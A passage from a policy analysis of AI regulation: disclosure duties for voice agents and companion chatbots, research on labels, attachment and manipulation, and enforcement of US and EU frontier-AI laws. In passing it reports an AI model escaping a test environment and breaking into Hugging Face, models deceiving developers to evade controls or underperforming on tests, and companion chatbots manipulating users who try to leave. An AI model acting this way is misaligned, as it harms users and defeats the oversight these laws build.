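AB 1609 fills the gap on January 1, 2027. From then on, the chain must not represent the agent as human, so it breaks the law if the agent answers "yes" when the customer asks whether it is a real person. Because the voice would probably mislead a reasonable person, the chain must also disclose that the agent is artificial. The disclosure must be spoken, because it has to come in the medium the agent uses, and a line in the confirmation email isn't enough. If the customer asks for a person, the chain must make a good-faith effort to connect one within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day.

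A chain with $400 million in revenue would have none of these duties, and neither would a hospital phoning about an appointment.

The size of the company doesn't matter for the Hamburg call. Article 50 requires the provider of the voice system to design it so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. If the chain bought the system from a supplier, the supplier must build the notice in. The provider must also mark the synthetic audio so that software can recognize it. The customer can't hear this mark, and it may be lost over the phone line, so it doesn't replace the spoken notice. Article 50 doesn't give the customer a right to speak to a human.

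One opening sentence in the customer's language, such as "This is an AI assistant calling from your hotel," would satisfy the disclosure rules in both places.

The cost of leaving it out is harder to compare. AB 1609 doesn't define a single violation. If every call without a notice counts, 1,000 calls could cost the chain

$5,000 + 999 × $10,000 = $9,995,000

If a court treats the missing notice as one violation, the maximum penalty is $5,000. In Europe, the maximum would be 3% of the chain's turnover, or $60 million, though a regulator would be very unlikely to impose that much for one missing sentence.

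### What an inspector could prove

An inspector can test the chain by booking a room, changing the dates and checking whether the call that follows includes the notice. If 60 such calls all include it, the 3/n rule from safety testing gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of calls that don't, which is good enough here. The chain could cheat by recognizing inspectors' bookings, so inspectors would need to use ordinary names and payment cards.

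Complaints are less reliable, because customers who think the agent is human have no reason to complain. A regulator who receives few complaints can't tell whether companies are complying or their agents are convincing.

Inspectors can answer most of the remaining questions from the company's records. Call logs and settings show whether the notice was switched on, and they can prove that the voice was an AI, which may be impossible to tell from a recording. They are also the practical way to check a three-hour reminder, because testing it directly would mean chatting with a companion app for three hours.

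How much a prosecutor must prove also depends on the trigger. Under the 2019 bot law, a prosecutor must prove that the person using the bot intended to deceive, which is difficult without internal messages or a witness. Under SB 243, someone who relies on the duty toward minors must show that the company knew the user's age. A dispute over whether a reasonable person would be misled could lead to an experiment like Jones and Bergen's, with each side hiring its own experts. New York's attorney general does not have to prove any of these things once a product counts as a companion.

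A mark on content is much harder to police than a notice in a conversation. A conversation takes place on a service that somebody operates, so an inspector knows whom to hold responsible. But people share pictures and recordings across many services, and cropping, compressing or screenshotting them can remove the mark. An unmarked picture may be a genuine photograph, an AI picture that lost its mark, or the product of a model that never added one. The inspector may not be able to tell which, or find out who made it.

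Marking is easier to enforce when someone has to put their name to the content. An inspector who sees an advertisement, for example, can tell whose product it is selling. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1050, which California's legislature passed to require disclosure in advertisements that prominently feature a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated person who isn't recognizable as anyone real. New York passed a similar law in 2025.

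### Obvious to whom?

The exception for obvious cases prevents some pointless notices, such as telling someone who opens an app called an AI assistant that it is an AI. Under Article 50, a case is obvious if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would realize, in the circumstances of use, that they are interacting with an AI. California's "reasonable person" test works similarly.

But children, people with dementia and people experiencing delusions are not the observant person described in the law, and they may need the notice most. The company is also the first to judge whether its own product needs a notice, and employers make a similar first judgment under New York City's hiring law. SB 243 doesn't explain how to apply its test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) suggests that companies may want to disclose even if they believe many consumers would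 realize they are talking to an AI. Cautious companies will therefore probably give unnecessary notices, and others can leave the notice out and argue that it wasn't needed.

Jones and Bergen's results suggest a better way to limit the exception for obvious cases. If judges who are trying to identify the machine mistake it for the human 73% of the time, a conversation's style can't make it obvious that one party is an AI. Only the setting can, such as a permanent label on the screen. A legislature could limit the exception to labeled settings and require the notice in every phone call, where there is no screen to display a label.

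### Free speech, research and fiction

In the United States, a duty to disclose can conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, because that right also protects people from being made to say what the government chooses. Businesses get less of this protection. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A requirement that a hotel's AI say it is an AI when it makes phone calls should easily pass this test.

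Disclosure is harder to require for political speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and someone who uses a bot to post political opinions could claim similar protection. The size of a label matters too. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election media, partly because the required label could fill the whole screen of a parody video.

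The new limits on what a chatbot may say to children are more vulnerable to legal challenge than a required notice, because they forbid speech as well as require it. Some also take a side on a disputed question. Everyone agrees that a chatbot isn't human, but philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, and these limits ban chatbots from claiming that they are. States can answer that they are protecting children from manipulation, and that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech, a question the judge in the Garcia case left open.

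Research sometimes needs undisclosed AI. Jones and Bergen's experiment would have been impossible if the programs had identified themselves as AI, but the judges had agreed to take part and knew that one partner would be a machine. By contrast, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025, some under invented identities such as a trauma counselor. California's 2019 law would probably not have covered this, since nobody was selling anything or seeking votes. An exemption for research should therefore require consent or approval by an ethics board, not just a scientific purpose.

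Disclosure rules should be looser for fiction, because a character who keeps repeating that it is software ruins the story. SB 243 exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. Article 50 lets the makers of evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes disclose them in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Washington's ban is harder to reconcile with role-play, since a user may ask a chatbot to play a detective who insists that he is human. A company could put a permanent label outside the story and let the detective stay in character. But if the user steps out of the story to ask whether they are talking to a person, the chatbot should say no.

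## Does telling people they are talking to a machine protect them?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI helps those who don't already know it and would act differently if they did. This may be true of someone who gets a sales call. Users of companion apps usually know already, since they chose to talk to an AI, and they can grow attached to it anyway. A required notice should deter deception and make fraud easier to prove, but nobody has shown that it prevents emotional dependence. Lawmakers who want to prevent dependence have to limit how companies design these products or earn money from them, and experiments support some of those limits much better than others.

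### Sales calls

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a sales call from a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought it knew less, although its abilities hadn't changed. Customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly, so the effect may have shrunk since 2019.

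A newer field experiment found a smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had an automated dispatcher phone 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the dispatcher began by disclosing that it was a chatbot. The two results aren't directly comparable, because buying something is a bigger step than responding to a dispatcher. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made calls 24.9% longer and drivers more willing to accept orders, and results improved even when the chatbot disclosed its identity. A company can therefore obey a disclosure law and win back some of the lost business by making the voice sound more human.

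Some of these customers may have refused a good offer because they disliked talking to a machine, so disclosure didn't necessarily leave them better off. But the information clearly mattered to them, and an 80% fall in sales gives a dishonest seller a strong reason to withhold it. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### Arguments and advertisements

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument seems to make it no less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points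 on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

Without a label, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. So the label did inform people, but it didn't affect their opinion of the policy, perhaps because they could judge the evidence in the message for themselves. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys earlier studies, which had mixed results. In some of them, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But a reader can give an argument a low rating and still be persuaded by it, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after people read the message.

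An AI label also failed to reduce persuasion in live conversation. In the last week of July 2026, just before Europe's disclosure duty took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. In both groups, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's actual instructions to persuade them and conceal that aim.

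Telling people about a commercial motive has not worked as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers each chose an e-book to keep from a catalog in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot reduced the figure to 55.5%. That reduction was not statistically significant, but the samples were small enough that the true reduction could be 10 points or more.

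The two disclosures of motive may have had different effects because one was much more specific. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instruction to hide its purpose, while Salvi and colleagues only warned them that it would promote some products. People may also care less about being steered toward a novel than toward a political opinion. Either way, telling people that they were talking to an AI was the least useful disclosure. A law against covert persuasion would work better if it required companies to disclose what they have told the chatbot to achieve and let auditors check that the disclosure is true.

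### Attachment to a known machine

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long trials of how chatbots affect people emotionally. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. All the participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Even so, those who used it for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less at the end of the trial, after adjusting for their starting levels.

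This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because participants decided how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a regression coefficient of 0.03 on a scale of 1 to 4), but slightly less dependent (−0.06 on a scale of 1 to 5). The trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

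The evidence that design matters is stronger. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used the steering technique from interpretability research to make one model more or less eager to form a relationship, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The most eager versions simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model, which they talked to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

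The relationship-seeking versions increased people's sadness at parting from the AI by 6 points out of 100, and their desire for AI companionship in the future by almost as much. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. They also became less appealing over time, with people rating them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. That pattern is an early sign of dependence, but it doesn't establish that someone is dependent. People in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so a notice telling them so could not have removed these differences.

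Individual cases can be much more intense than these averages. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot during a lonely and stressful period. An update made the chatbot colder, and the user grieved for it while knowing it wasn't human.

### Do repeated reminders help?

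Several of the new laws require companion apps to repeat the notice. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that such reminders could be useless or even harmful. They worry that a reminder could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Their paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, and they accept that carefully worded and timed reminders may help in some contexts. They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (MSUToday, 2026).

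The reminders that the law would require might hurt users who already know they are talking to a machine and find that painful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant who was confiding in an AI companion felt sad about it because "it feels like I have no one else." No reminder prompted the remark, and we can't tell from it how common the feeling is.

Reminders can also fail to correct users' mistaken beliefs. After a month with the relationship-seeking versions, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. Telling them they are talking to an AI does not contradict that belief.

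Reminders may still help children or people who lose track of what they are talking to. They are easy to provide, so it makes more sense to test them than to abolish them. But while their effects remain uncertain, regulators should not count them as protection against dependence.

### What people gain from a humanlike AI

Humanlike design has benefits. Talking is an easy way to use a computer, and participants in Salvi and colleagues' study were more satisfied choosing a book with a chatbot than with a search page. Warmth adds less to usefulness, since people in the British trial found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the colder ones.

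The more important claim is that companions relieve loneliness. The main evidence is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). In one experiment, which To Vima describes, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness every day for a week, and some of them talked daily to a companion. Later trials have been less encouraging. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, compared a chatbot with a fellow student. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice.

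| Trial | Participants and length | Comparison | Effect of the AI on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | About 1,100 people, one week | No companion | Fell by an average of 16 points out of 100 among companion users |
| Li and colleagues | 296 new university students, two weeks | Texting another student, or writing a journal | None; only texting a student reduced it |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Life as usual | Increased |

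These results may be compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel better that day and still take the place of a phone call or a dinner with friends. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the French participants ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. But the trials also used different products and participants. The French researchers asked ordinary adults to have conversations that many might not have sought out. The comparison with students also put the chatbot at a slight disadvantage, because the student pairs had briefly met in person first (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026).

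Someone who is housebound and has no visitors may be choosing between an AI companion and no company. Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults in which loneliness reportedly declined. For adults, the evidence doesn't justify banning AI companions, but it gives governments little reason to promote them as a cure for loneliness.

### Limits on design

The best-supported limit is a ban on pressuring people to stay when they try to leave a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a language model to chat with popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases the companion replied manipulatively, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults and found that they increased engagement after the goodbye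 by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so they would lose very little under a ban.

A ban that covered only goodbyes would be too narrow. People said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in the three sets of chat records the researchers checked, although the share was above half in some of the longest. Companions can also pressure users at other times. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it.

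New York's new law for minors is broader and also restricts simulated emotion, flattery, personal opinions and the use of things a child confided earlier. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. The evidence for these restrictions is uneven. In the British trial, letting the model remember past conversations had little effect on attachment, though the participants were adults.

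That trial also suggests that if a law banned only the most extreme displays of feeling, a company that toned down its companion to comply could make it harder for people to leave. Attachment was greatest when the model was set to half the maximum level of relationship-seeking, and lower at the maximum, where people seem to have found it off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum. We can't tell which traits matter most, because the researchers varied claims of feeling together with humor, self-disclosure and other habits.

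A design standard could avoid this problem by limiting the effect instead of listing forbidden phrases. California moved in this direction in September 2026. According to Levy, a new law there makes chatbot developers work out how a model could harm children, explain what they did to remove those dangers, and undergo an audit by an independent party. Assessments of attachment would need to include conversations with people in distress and last for weeks, because a warm model makes its best impression in the first session. The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* gives the example of a troubled teenager who turns to a companion chatbot late at night, and argues that safety then depends on what the chatbot does, not on the company's disclosures.

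Age limits are simpler, but they take away the benefits along with the risks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket bans and age verification, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support, which a ban would take away. The experiments above mostly involved adults, so they provide little evidence about children. The case for stricter rules for minors therefore depends on the view, also found in gambling and alcohol law, that children are less able to judge such risks. Limiting manipulative features for minors seems a better first step than banning minors entirely.

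Any of these rules could hurt people who are already attached to an AI companion, because they can grieve when its replies suddenly become cold. Companies should have to warn users before making such a change, and introduce it gradually unless the old behavior is dangerous.

### Limits on earning money from attachment

Companion apps earn more from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases when people stay longer. Klein wanted a limit on companions that manipulate what people buy, and the e-book experiment suggests where to set it. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, which was not significantly more than with the search page. Most of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. A law could let companies sell the top position in a list but forbid them to buy or sell persuasion in the conversation itself.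 The case for this rule is stronger for companions, because users may trust them more than a shopping assistant.

Under that rule, subscription apps would still have a reason to make people attached. A legislature could require easy cancellation, or forbid companies from charging to restore a companion's affection or memories. Banning paid companions altogether would be harder to defend, because it would take them away from adults who value them and make free apps depend even more on advertising.

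## How would these rules be enforced?

American states enforce their frontier AI laws mainly by checking whether companies kept promises they wrote themselves, and the largest fines equal what a big developer earns in minutes. European regulators can fine a company far more and order it to withdraw a model. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none has passed.

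### One template in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws require these large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report on its intended uses, its restrictions and their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

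| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous channel inside the company | No provisions | Protection and an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the employee |
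| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are similar enough to have become a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks.

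An attorney general can easily tell whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company ignored it, because the evidence is inside the company. Illinois will have audit reports from 2028, and before that its attorney general can hear from employees through a workplace hotline. Large developers there must also give their directors a quarterly summary of employee reports, so the directors can't easily claim ignorance later. New York's law has no audit or whistleblower rules, so its attorney general will have to rely more on company filings, leaks and the office's own investigations.

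Good evidence helps enforce a company's promises only if those promises are definite. The template also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith. A company can run weak tests without breaking that rule if it describes them accurately.

### What a fine is worth

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $5.7 million an hour. The highest fine in New York or Illinois is therefore worth

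$3 million ÷ $5.7 million per hour ≈ 0.53 hours

or about half an hour's revenue. For a company that has just crossed the $500 million line, the same fine is worth about two days' revenue, so a fixed sum weighs most on the smallest developers it covers.

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The same 3% limit applies to failing to disclose that an AI is not human.

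Suppose the company could launch a model a week early by skipping a required step, and the extra week would bring in $100 million of profit. If p is the chance of having to pay a fine F, the threat outweighs the gain only when

p × F > $100 million

A $3 million fine wouldn't deter a violation even if the company were certain to pay it, but a $1.5 billion fine would once the chance of paying exceeded about 7%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of a penalty would have to be higher than that.

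American penalties could add up to more than the headline figures. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, so an attorney general might charge several at once. By contrast, the June draft of the Great American AI Act capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could then cost up to $365 million, still less than 1% of the $50 billion company's revenue.

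An order to stop selling a model can hurt a developer more than any of these fines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or make the developer withdraw it. If the $50 billion company earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, each day off that market would cost it about $34 million, more than eleven times the maximum fine in Illinois.

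### Which incidents reach a regulator

A short deadline is useful only if the law covers the incident. Under California's definition, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute whether an incident met any of these conditions.

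Federal drafts have handled the problem differently. The June draft did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, but it left out deception. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, built on the core of that draft, in July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists both deception and loss of control, and loss of control is reportable even if no one is injured. An escape from a test environment would therefore probably have been reportable under the July bill.

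LawAI attributes a similar gap in European incident reporting to a single definition. Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that broke out of a test and entered another company's network could fall outside that definition if staff stopped it before it caused any of these harms. The voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the incident, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

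Near misses let regulators learn about dangers before anyone is badly hurt. A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small agency, but requiring only a short form for minor incidents and a full report for serious ones would keep the work manageable. Companies may also hesitate to report if they could be fined for what they disclose. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and an AI law could offer developers the same protection for near misses.

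Deadlines also depend on when the company notices an incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Even with a 72-hour deadline, a report could have come almost ten days after the attack. A duty to monitor models would speed up reports more than cutting the deadline further.

### The FTC's investigation

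The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun investigating AI companies under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, without a new AI law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

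Subpoenas let the FTC see documents that a company wouldn't publish voluntarily. To prove deception, the FTC would still need to find a claim that misled customers about something important to them. The state laws may help because they make companies put their safety practices in writing. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. Harm to chatbot users fits this test better than a break-in at another technology company does.

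The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense under this general power. Instead, it typically obtains an order that binds the company, often for 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates it. An order could, for example, require outside assessments of Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety practices. But it would bind only the company that received it, not its competitors.

### How Congress moved away from preemption

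In 2025 some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that moratorium from a budget bill in July by a vote of 99 to 1. The preemption in the June 2026 draft was much narrower. It would last three years and apply only to state laws on developing models. Trahan's office argued in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make the leading state rules national standards.

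Critics thought the states would give up too much. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption clause.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited its preemption of state law to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors still aimed it at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters defended uniform rules as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork." A tougher Senate draft in September would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden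 state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Two days after Stan's report, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further. By December, none of the three main federal proposals would displace stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

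The patchwork argument is weak for the three existing laws, because a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest, for instance by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The argument would be stronger if states set conflicting technical standards, such as different tests for the same danger.

All three state laws let a developer comply through a federal standard that the state designates as substantially equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also requires the federal standard to mandate audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress could therefore relieve companies of much of the overlapping paperwork, without preempting the state laws, by passing a law at least as strong.

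### Three proposals in December 2026

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
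| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), he had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

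His bill would be the easiest to enforce in one respect, because officials can see at once when a company has released a model without approval. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria," and the bill would give that practice a legal basis. A company refused informally today may not know what to fix. A licensing law could require officials to publish their criteria and give reasons, though it would also make them responsible for every model they approved.

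The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Its threshold for a catastrophe was about as high as California's, so an AI agent might repeatedly break into small companies without ever meeting it. Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19. Obernolte, who co-led the original, is not formally a sponsor of the new one.

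The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals, said it leaves Utah and other states room to set their own safeguards. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which could help a victim like Hugging Face recover its costs.

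The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on capability gains, CAISI would need an agreed way to measure capability, and a company could try to stay under the limit by deliberately doing badly on the chosen test. Limits on computing power or other inputs would be easier to check against records.

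Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. Congress could bring simple duties such as incident reporting into force much sooner, even though a regulator needs time to hire people and write standards. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write three sets of rules, which is very quick for federal rules that require public comment.

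None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form this year. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would need to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Enough people to do the work

A rule that requires testing before release is only as effective as the agency enforcing it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warns that such a rule "binds in proportion to" the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also questions whether the United States needs to build a private industry of assessors for about five frontier companies, since government assessors could be faster and more independent.

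Enforcement may not require a very large staff. Suppose five companies each submit eight models a year, including those for internal use, and each review takes ten specialists one month. The agency would need 400 person-months a year for reviews, or about 33 full-time specialists. It would have to hire them away from companies that can pay much more. It would also need other staff to investigate incidents, write rules and defend its decisions in court.

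An understaffed agency will let models through untested if companies may release them once the review deadline has passed. If companies must instead wait for a decision, the staff shortage will in effect ban new models, even though legislators never voted for a ban. Congress could let officials extend a review once, for a fixed period and with written reasons, and could fund the reviewers by charging developers a fee.

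The July FRONTIER Act did little to build such an agency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for creating its regulator, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in its list of definitions. The bill gave this official rules to write, reports to receive and auditors to license, but no money and no power to subpoena documents. If a company had filed a vague incident report, the official could only have asked it for more information. The bill also dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers.

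### Models that never go on sale

Approval before release doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act draft has government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. The July FRONTIER Act also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's internal use and required large developers to report catastrophic risks from such use.

Neither approach would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was still testing the research model when it escaped. Government evaluators would have had to review the test environment before the model ran in it. They would also need permission to stop a test themselves, since an official who notices an escape and must request an order from Washington may act hours too late. OpenAI's system can halt a job within 35 seconds of a command, and a law could let an on-site evaluator give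 that command.

Officials also have to know that an internal model exists. Evaluators who work inside the company can learn about it from staff and records of computing use. Outside officials depend more on the company's declarations, so protecting whistleblowers is especially valuable for this kind of rule.

### Open models and foreign developers

An emergency order can stop a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not copies that people have already downloaded. For open models, approval before publication is therefore much more useful than the power to act later. Officials could require approval only for models that seem likely to cause severe harm, because a wrong refusal hurts researchers and small businesses as well as the developer.

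The rules would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. The July FRONTIER Act covered any company in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a large enough model, wherever it was based. If a foreign company has American customers, servers or bank accounts, a court can enforce a fine against it. But a foreign laboratory that only publishes model weights may have nothing in the United States to seize. Officials could instead restrict the American companies that host its models or build products on them, although individuals could still download copies from elsewhere.

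The European Union requires many developers from outside the bloc to appoint a representative there before they offer a general-purpose model. This gives regulators someone to question, but the representative can't make a distant company pay. If a model is open, though, regulators can download and test its weights without the developer's permission, and they could at least warn hospitals, banks and agencies about what they found.

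Some opponents of strict rules argue that blocking an American model is pointless if a foreign one can do the same things. That is a good objection when an equally capable open model already exists. Otherwise, a delay of a few months can still give operators of important systems time to fix weaknesses that the new model would expose.

### Keeping the regulator independent

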